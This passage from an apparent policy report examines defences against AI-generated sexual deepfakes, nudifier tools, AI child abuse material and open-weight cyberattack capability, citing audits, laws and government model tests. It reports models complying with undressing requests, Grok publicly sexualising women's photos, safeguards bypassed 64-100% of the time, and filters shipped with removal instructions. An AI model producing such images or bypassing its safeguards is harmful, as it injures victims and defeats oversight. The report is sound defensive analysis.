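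Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a similar method to study what happened after the deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed on May 5, 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a law against sharing such images. They used other pornographic categories on three other websites to estimate how much deepfake activity those sites would have had without the closure and the law. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate until the study ended in September.

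Civitai's ban came in the same month, so these results also suggest that the ban did not cause a large fall in deepfakes on those three sites. That evidence is weak, because people arriving from MrDeepfakes could have hidden a fall. The researchers did not set out to study Civitai, and it would be hard to separate the effects of the two events with their data.

Changes in how people make the images also limit the effect of removing tailored models. Hawkins and his co-authors found that training a model of one person took about 20 photographs, which are easy to find for a celebrity. Newer methods can work from a single photograph, without a model of that person. In Cui and colleagues' sample of 24,105 sexual images and videos, 56% targeted people who were not celebrities. Deleting models of named women would do little for most of these victims, because their abusers are more likely to use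 a general image editor, a model adapted to undress anyone, or a service that runs one.

### Services that run models for visitors

Hugging Face lets people publish small web applications called Spaces, many of which let visitors use AI models in a browser. The watchdog group AI Forensics investigated Spaces in June and July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests.

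The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. An AI model then reviewed the code of those that produced images or video to see whether they checked requests or results. Of the nearly 500 Spaces in the sample, only 3% (about 15) checked the images they produced, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. The review covered only safeguards that a Space's creator had written into its code, so a Space with no such safeguards could still use a model that refused some requests.

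To test this, the researchers asked each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied with a simple request that used no tricks. Nine is a small sample, but these were among the easiest models for a visitor to find.

For the third test, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what visitors asked for. The Spaces generated no images and showed every visitor an error message. In a week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests. The results give percentages based on different totals, so the table includes approximate counts calculated from the percentages.

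| Type of request | Percentage | Base | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% | All requests | 790 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person pictured | 83% | Sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a woman | 95% | Requests to undress or sexualise someone | 620 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% | Sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% | All requests | 39 |

About 61% of all requests were attempts to undress or sexualise someone, and about 5% were sexual requests that targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the share of sexual requests a minimum, because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But the share could be too high for Spaces in general. The researchers did not record who sent each request, so one person who kept rewording a failed request could appear many times. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

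The low share of recognisable people fits what Cui and colleagues found on 4chan. Services that edit any photograph endanger private individuals more than models of celebrities do, and a hosting site has much more control over these services. It can test a Space before promoting it, require a filter, or shut it down. Abusers would then need another service or their own hardware.

Few creators have added these filters on their own. Wang and colleagues found a common safety filter in only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in their collection, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. They recommend that hosting sites and companies that run models apply their own filters, which users can't remove. Companies that run models can also keep a model available after its original host deletes it. The researchers found 3,930 entries for prohibited models at two companies that sell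 access to image generators.

The main source for Hugging Face's response is a letter from Margaret Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Citing reporting by WIRED, Hassan wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used and was working on it. The company had also said that it was technically unable to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain these limits and say how many Spaces it had removed.

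Filtering everything may well be difficult, because each Space runs its own code and handles requests in its own way. But a site can find the worst Spaces by testing them, without reading every request. On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images, in an update to the web page for its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It had already used the prototype to find Spaces that could. Hugging Face could run similar tests, starting with the most popular image editors, and require their creators to add filters.

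Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police service for reporting illegal online content and the French media regulator.

By November, Hugging Face was still enforcing its rules unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. Stokel-Walker also mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which could give the site far more money for moderation if NVIDIA chooses to spend it that way.

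### Laws against generators of child abuse images

Hosting sites can decide how to treat many kinds of model. A law against a particular kind of generator removes that choice and also applies to people who keep the file on their own computers.

In February 2025 the UK government introduced what it described as the world's first offence covering image generators designed for CSAM. Its Crime and Policing Bill criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition covers electronic information as well as programs, so it can include a small add-on file.

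The ban on possession is important because people can run these generators on their own computers. Police who find one on a suspect's computer can act even if the suspect has deleted every image. But they still need a reason to search, and prosecutors have to show that someone made or adapted the generator to produce abuse images. A general image generator falls outside the offence even if it can produce them. Models adapted for adult pornography are likely to cause the most arguments, because some of them can also depict children.

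A moderator at a hosting site who tests whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if the model produces it. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests lawfully. This would make it easier to check models before and after release, but only for organisations that obtain permission.

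Other laws have focused on the images. Transformer noted in July 2025 that sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in the United States and the UK, but that neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. Medeiros and colleagues describe the same gap in the US Take It Down Act, which covers people who share the images and platforms that host them, but not people who supply models or teach others to use them.

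The European Union has chosen a wider ban than the UK. As Bouchaud and Semenzin explain, the European Parliament approved a measure on June 16, 2026 against AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, or that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. That could include many of the Spaces in the audit, though it may be hard to decide whether a Space's creator or the company hosting it is responsible.

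Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote that the ban would take effect on December 2, 2026, if the EU's member governments formally approved it. Medeiros and colleagues expected it no earlier than December 2027, but they wrote before the Parliament voted, so the earlier date is more likely to be right. If so, regulators have had only a few days to enforce the ban.

Police have had some success against people who use AI to make abuse images. In early 2025 they made dozens of arrests connected to an international online group with hundreds of members, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Investigators were able to find members through the group.

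People who publish these generators are easier to find than those who only use them at home. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to read listings, and classified 1,105 of the models in their collection as advertising sexual content involving minors. Some of the AI's classifications will be wrong, and the count doesn't measure how many of the models would meet the UK definition or produce realistic images. But the researchers found the models with ordinary keyword searches on public sites, and hosting companies and police could run the same kind of search.

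## Removing content and tools from platforms

Many people who make sexual deepfakes never visit a model-hosting site. They upload a photograph to a website or app that generates the deepfake, then post the result or send it to someone. Platforms can act against both the images and these tools, which people often call "nudify" apps or nudifiers.

Removing content and tools does not require knowing which model made a picture. A moderator can judge the image itself, and a nudifier depends on other companies for its web address, visitors and payments. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues considered action against the distribution of such images feasible, and lawmakers have since made some of it compulsory.

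### Recognising known images

Large platforms receive too many uploads for people to look at each one, so they use software to recognise pictures that somebody has already identified. The usual technique is hash matching, which reduces each picture to a short code, or hash, that works like a fingerprint. StopNCII uses it for intimate images of adults. Meta developed the service with SWGfL, a British charity, and *How StopNCII.org Works* describes the main steps:

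1. A woman selects the picture on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on her device calculates the hash. The picture itself never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII shares the hash with participating companies.
4. Each company compares the hash with those of pictures on its own service.
5. If two hashes match, the company checks whether the picture breaks its rules and, if so, removes it.

A company that makes the comparison during upload can block a copy before anyone sees it.

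StopNCII uses an ordinary checksum for videos, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. For photographs it uses hashes that reflect the general pattern of the image, so a resized or compressed copy has a similar hash. One method produces a 256-bit hash, and a common setting counts two images as a match if no more than 31 bits differ. Cropping or filters can still prevent a match.

The system's main weakness, as Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out, is that it recognises only known images. Someone with a nudifier can make another picture from the same photograph in moments, and it will have a different hash. The woman also needs a copy of an image to calculate its hash, but she may know only that her classmates have seen one.

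By November 2025 people were using StopNCII to protect 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The service had supported over 785,000 cases, and Bluesky had just joined. These figures measure use of the service, not how many uploads it has blocked.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to view CSAM, runs a similar system for this material. Its list contains 3,224,085 hashes, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. A version of the system for smaller companies compared 12.6 million images and videos with the list in 2025 and found 16,339 matches, or about one in 770, according to IWF's *Image Intercept*. These figures don't measure how much new material the system missed.

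Companies also use different hash formats for video, so one company's hash list may be useless to another. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project to recalculate hashes for known videos in formats that Google's and Meta's systems can use. The project has processed more than 784,000 videos, over half of them in 2025.

British regulators increasingly require platforms to look for illegal images before anyone complains. In September 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November it strengthened its rules on CSAM (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that these rules extend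 hash matching to more sites, including pornography services.

### The Take It Down Act

American law relies more on requests from victims. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which Donald Trump signed on May 19, 2025, sets criminal penalties for people who publish intimate images and civil rules for platforms.

The criminal part covers real images and "digital forgeries". A forgery must show an identifiable person and be realistic enough that a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic image. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the image shows. They must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to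 publish a forgery is also a crime.

The Act uses an earlier law's definition of an intimate image, which requires nudity or sexual activity. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini will therefore usually fall outside the definition, even if she finds it humiliating.

Under the civil part, the person in the image, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request. She must identify the image, state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A new image made from the same photograph is not an identical copy, so she has to send another request.

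The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on May 19, 2026, after platforms had a year to prepare. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and announced a website for complaints about platforms. The FTC also encourages platforms to use hashes to stop removed images from reappearing, and to share those hashes with StopNCII.

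The FTC wrote to 15 large technology companies before the deadline. Afterwards it warned 12 companies that offer nudifiers because, it said, they appeared to have no process for removal requests. This was a limited use of the law, since a company could comply by deleting images on request while its nudifier continued to make new ones.

The Act's criminal provisions have had a clearer result. In June 2026, American authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had reported the site to the Americans, who shared their evidence with France.

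Critics of the Take It Down Act worry most about wrongful removal. Miers (2025) accepted in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that intimate image abuse does serious harm, but called the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Other critics fear false reports against lawful adult, LGBTQ and political material, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*.

The incentives support this concern. A platform isn't liable under the Act for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but it risks a penalty for leaving an unlawful one up. Suppose a platform is 99% sure that a request is invalid, but expects the maximum penalty if it wrongly refuses. Refusing has an expected cost of about $531, while removing the picture costs almost nothing, so the platform will remove it.

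In *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, Feiner (2026) also raised the possibility that the law would help government censors more than victims. The FTC chooses which platforms to pursue, so an administration could threaten a platform that criticises it and ignore a friendly one.

It is hard to say how much wrongful removal has occurred, because the Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to publish their decisions. Congress could reduce the risk without extending the 48-hour deadline by adding to the Act two protections from American copyright law, which has a similar removal system. Copyright law lets people contest a removal and makes those who knowingly submit false claims liable for damages.

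### The tools and their suppliers

Deleting an image does not stop the person who made it from making another. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and online abuse, has therefore looked at how people find nudifiers.

Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, identified 31 websites by starting from known nudifiers and looking for others with similar audiences, keywords and links. In May 2025 the sites received a total of 20.7 million visits, ranging from 375 for the smallest to almost 4 million for the largest. Closing a few of the largest would therefore affect far more people than closing many small ones.

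Searches for common terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to at least one nudifier within the first 20 results. On Bing, a nudifier was the top result for each of the three terms tested. Researchers also counted 410,592 online mentions of the tools over five years, more than 70% of them on X. Many of these mentions probably came from automated accounts, as Craanen explained in 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*.

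A larger study, ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), found 181 sites with about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. It searched more widely than the earlier study and counted visitors rather than visits, so the two figures do not show that use had doubled. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives better evidence of growth for one widely reported nudifier, whose main site had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier that year.

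ISD also estimated how people reached the ten most popular sites over three months.

| Route to the site | Visits | Share | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct visit | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Domain registrars and web hosts |
| Unpaid search result | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Link on another website | 26.0 million | 16.1% | The linking site |
| Social network | 5.8 million | 3.6% | The social network |
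| Display advert | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising companies |

Even if search engines removed every link to these sites, that would prevent at most a quarter of the visits. The effect on new users could be greater, because some people who now type the address directly must first have found the site in a search. The figures are estimates from a web analytics company and don't show how many visitors made an image.

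App stores have done more than search engines. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps that could digitally undress people on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, though many users may have wanted them for ordinary photo editing. The stores deleted most of these apps. ISD still found many nudifiers in March, but the same searches returned none in June.

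That is a real improvement, but it covers only apps that advertise what they do. A general photo editor with weak safeguards can produce the same images without using the words a store searches for. Browser-based editors like those in the Hugging Face audit also remain available, and ISD's searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo still returned links to nudifiers on the first page.

Platforms have also had trouble enforcing their advertising rules. Meta prohibits adverts for nudifiers, yet ISD found more than 600 identical ones aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times between November 2025 and April 2026. The difficulty was probably not technical, because matching identical text is an old and simple method.

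The sites also rely on a small number of suppliers. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, served 104 of the 181 sites. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that, in another sample of 85 nudifiers, Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 and Google let people sign in to 53. These companies could disrupt much of the market by withdrawing their services. ISD says there is no indication that the suppliers know about this use of their services, and warns that operators can quickly switch to new suppliers. Some operators already run several sites, so they can keep some customers if they lose one address.

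Cutting off payments has become harder too. ISD found that some sites showed customers a familiar card payment page but passed the money through cryptocurrency companies, which makes it difficult for a card company to see what the customer is buying. At least four of the 28 sites it examined closely accepted the messaging app Telegram's currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores.

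### Bans on nudification tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, makes it a crime to provide these tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing reported intimate images. The ban accompanies the offence for generators of child abuse images. ISD considered it too early to judge the Act's effect. British app stores still don't have the same duty as social networks and search engines to assess and reduce illegal material.

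The European Union's wider ban, which could also apply to general image editors, was due to start in December 2026. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) described it as part of a package of changes to the EU's AI Act.

Enforcement will be difficult where operators are abroad or hide their identity. ISD could identify only 14 companies behind the 181 sites, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One of the most popular sites was registered in England and Belize, and its terms of service were under Estonian law. A ban may be more useful against the sites' suppliers, since a host or payment company with offices in London cannot easily ignore a court order.

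A ban can also fail in court if it is worded too broadly. Minnesota passed its own law against nudification technology, and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick, who writes about technology law at Techdirt, condemned both nudifiers and Grok but thought the law was far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A successful challenge would leave the state with no ban.

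### Grok

Control should be easiest when one corporate group owns the model, the service and the platform. xAI runs Grok's image generator on its own computers and belongs to the same group as X, where many of the images appeared. The group could refuse requests, delete images and close accounts without anyone else's cooperation.

Around the end of December 2025, many users began replying to women's photographs on X, asking Grok to undress or sexualise the women. Grok posted the altered pictures in public replies, where the women and their followers could see them. ISD counted over 428,000 posts between November and April 1 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them in the two weeks before January 11. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January that Grok had generated 3 million sexualised images, more than 20,000 of them apparently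 of children.

On January 9 xAI restricted access to paying users, who could still make the images. On January 14 it added safeguards against undressing edits. ISD found that Grok appeared to have stopped complying with such requests, although people still posted more than 33,000 of them in February and 15,000 in March. The decline may mean that refusals discouraged people from asking, but media attention had also fallen. Some of the December images were still on X in late March.

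Later tests found a partial improvement. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes how WIRED looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women. Researchers told WIRED that images that undress real people seemed to have become less common since January. The companies removed the material after WIRED asked about it.

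WIRED also tried similar requests on other companies' products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Google's Gemini refused one and carried out another. This was a small test, but it suggests that xAI could have done more with existing methods. xAI had chosen looser limits on sexual material as a selling point, and its terms of service still allowed "sexual situations".

Regulators acted more slowly than xAI could have. Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards and still hadn't shown that its new ones worked. In Britain, Ofcom and the data protection regulator opened parallel investigations. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after xAI changed the model.

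The financial risk may be more persuasive. Victims have sued xAI, and its parent company, SpaceX, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

Central control at least left evidence. Masnick later noted that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them. Nobody could have made such a report about a person running an open-weight generator at home.

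Grok's developer had all the technical controls that the developer of an open-weight model gives up, yet it released the feature without adequate safeguards. Once public pressure grew, it made a large difference within days. An assessment of ease of defence therefore has to consider whether the organisation at a control point has a reason to act, as well as whether it can.

### AI-generated child abuse material

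Platforms have stronger reasons to act against CSAM, which is illegal almost everywhere, but AI is making it harder to detect. In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF put 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

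These figures count what the IWF found, so they don't measure how much exists. Better detection may explain part of the increase in videos from 13 to 3,443, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Video generators also improved greatly over the same period. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the CSAM that the IWF deals with.

Platforms cannot detect a new video by matching its hash until somebody has found the video and confirmed that it is illegal. They therefore also need software that recognises abuse in pictures nobody has reported, and people to check its results. That software misses some abuse and flags some innocent pictures, and a false accusation of possessing CSAM can do great harm.

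Small add-on models make it hard to cut off the supply of abuse images. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum, including some that reproduced the faces of known abuse victims. Someone with such a model could make more pictures of a child even if every existing one were removed.

Police have to work out whether a picture shows a child who needs rescuing. IWF analysts often recognise an image as artificial only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. At one working day per video, one investigator would need about 15 years to check all 3,443 videos. Most cases may take less than a day, but any time spent looking for children who don't exist reduces the time available to find real victims.

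Offenders can exploit the same uncertainty in court. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which someone with genuine evidence of abuse claims that AI made it. Prosecutors may then need expert analysis to prove that a recording is real.

### Speed and private use

Even a platform that meets the 48-hour deadline may act too late. Suppose the number of new viewers a picture gets halves every 24 hours. Removing it after 48 hours prevents only a quarter of its eventual views. If the woman takes a day to find and report it, removal prevents only an eighth. Removal within an hour would prevent about 97%, and blocking the upload would prevent them all. In a school, the picture may reach everyone she knows on the first evening.

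StopNCII works on public services that have joined it and does not cover encrypted messages. The operator of an encrypted service cannot normally read messages in transit, though recipients can still report them. On Telegram, ISD found at least 36 automated accounts that make nude images, and some gave instructions for finding a replacement if Telegram removed them. Small sites may lack moderators or refuse to cooperate. Shared hash lists help sites that lack moderators, but sites that refuse to cooperate may respond only to legal action or the loss of their host.

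Some sexual deepfakes never reach a platform. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. The Take It Down Act covers publication and threats to publish, but not private creation.

Action against nudifiers can prevent some of this private abuse, because people who can't find a tool don't make the images in the first place. It is likely to work best on people who would not bother to install a model themselves, and will do little to stop those who learn how on forums such as 4chan.

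## How the ranking changes for cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud

The harm of a sexual deepfake grows as more people see it, so platforms can limit that harm. Locking a hospital's computers, spreading a disease or tricking a company into paying a false invoice doesn't require an audience. The last people who can stop these attacks are the target and whoever provides something the attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA or a bank transfer.

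Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, whether the threat is cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. The best defence still depends on the threat, because some targets can protect themselves much faster than others and a single failure causes far more harm in some cases.

### The same model on both sides

A model that finds software flaws helps both criminals trying to exploit them and engineers trying to fix them. The engineers have some advantages, since they can read the program's source code, search it before release and send one fix to every customer. Kapoor and colleagues relied partly on such advantages in 2024 when they judged cyber defence comparatively easy.

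Sayash Kapoor, that framework's first author, and Arvind Narayanan make a historical case for the same view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Fuzzers and similar tools have long been free to download, and software became safer as defenders adopted them. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

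Open-weight models can help defenders who lack access to the best closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into it in 2026. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai has made a similar argument for its newer GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not just a few companies.

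A hospital may still be unable to act on what such a tool finds. It can't take its patient records offline for every update, and some medical devices need the manufacturer to test each change. A school may have nobody whose main job is security. One critic quoted by The Next Web said that a ransomware gang, which locks computers and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

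### How far open-weight models lag on hacking

If closed models acquire a dangerous skill first, defenders have some time before anyone can download a model that has it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this delay. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

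The main test had 70 tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One range imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best when it was released.

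AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The upper figure is less certain because it comes from only a few cyber ranges. A model may also stall in a range because it plans badly over long periods rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run than Opus. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. Low prices help a school's contractor test its network as much as they help a criminal attack it, but the contractor also has to get the flaws fixed.

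AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. On the other hand, its ranges had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that the result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that marked unusually large advances in April 2026.

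The next test suggested that this might take a while. Before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, AISI tested the model with the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the 32-step range and a test in which a model had to develop working attacks for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average score on the browser test.

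| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser test | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the range, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could on its own attack a small, poorly defended company once someone had given it access to the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models had their main safeguards switched off for the comparison, so they were more capable in these tests than the public versions.

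GLM-5.3 came much closer weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws and that it scored 84.5% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights under the MIT License after a two-week staged release.

The model has 320 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 GB, which would fit across seven gaming graphics cards with 24 GB each. That is too much hardware for most homes, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

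In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had strong skills of the kind that had made Mythos Preview alarming. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

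Estimates of the current gap between open-weight and closed models vary with the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matches the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a harder cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two closed OpenAI models, tested without their cyber safeguards, got through it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, people may be able to download one with similar skills in the first half of 2027.

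### Using the preparation window

Defenders can prepare between the time a capability first appears in closed models and the time it appears in open-weight ones. This delay helps only if defenders can use the closed model while attackers can't, and if they finish their repairs before open-weight models gain the capability.

Anthropic tried to arrange this in April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software, but not to the public. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. A hospital that isn't a partner still benefits if the partners fix the software it uses.

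The model found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. In the open-source projects, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security researchers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

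Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and each report needed checking first. Companies that used another Anthropic model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Organisations with paid engineers and control of their own code can evidently make much better use of early access.

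The backlog of unfixed findings in open-source software kept growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November 9, of which maintainers had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, while recorded fixes had risen by 15. About 1,650 findings were duplicates.

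VulnCheck, which sells security services, probably undercounts fixes because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Even if they had fixed ten times as many flaws as VulnCheck counted, about 94% of the findings would remain unfixed. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a much larger total for Glasswing, at least 129,000 verified flaws. That total may cover different software, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

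The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the data as early as the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust results it would not publish in detail. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how much safer the software has become.

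Mythos Preview appeared on April 7, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so this window lasted a little under five months. Suppose that finding a flaw takes 30 days, checking it takes another 30 and writing the fix takes 14. Only the 14-day figure comes from Anthropic's data. A browser that updates itself within a week is safe after 81 days. A hospital that takes three months to install the same fix is safe after about 164 days, when the window has already closed. Installing the fix within a month would save the hospital 60 days, while cutting the search to ten days would save 20.

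Publishing a fix can also make a slow organisation less safe, because the change shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The experiment ran on isolated machines. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the same approach did not work on Chrome.

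This changes what makes a cyber defence easy. Mozilla can shorten the delay by releasing updates sooner, but the maker of a router or a hospital scanner may have no way to install updates automatically. Owners of such devices need protection that doesn't depend on the latest fix or on which model the attacker used. They can keep vulnerable machines off the internet, require a second proof of identity at login and store backups where an intruder can't reach them.

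People disagree about how much damage open-weight models have done so far. Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of major harm. A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit must still get people to visit the page that contains it.

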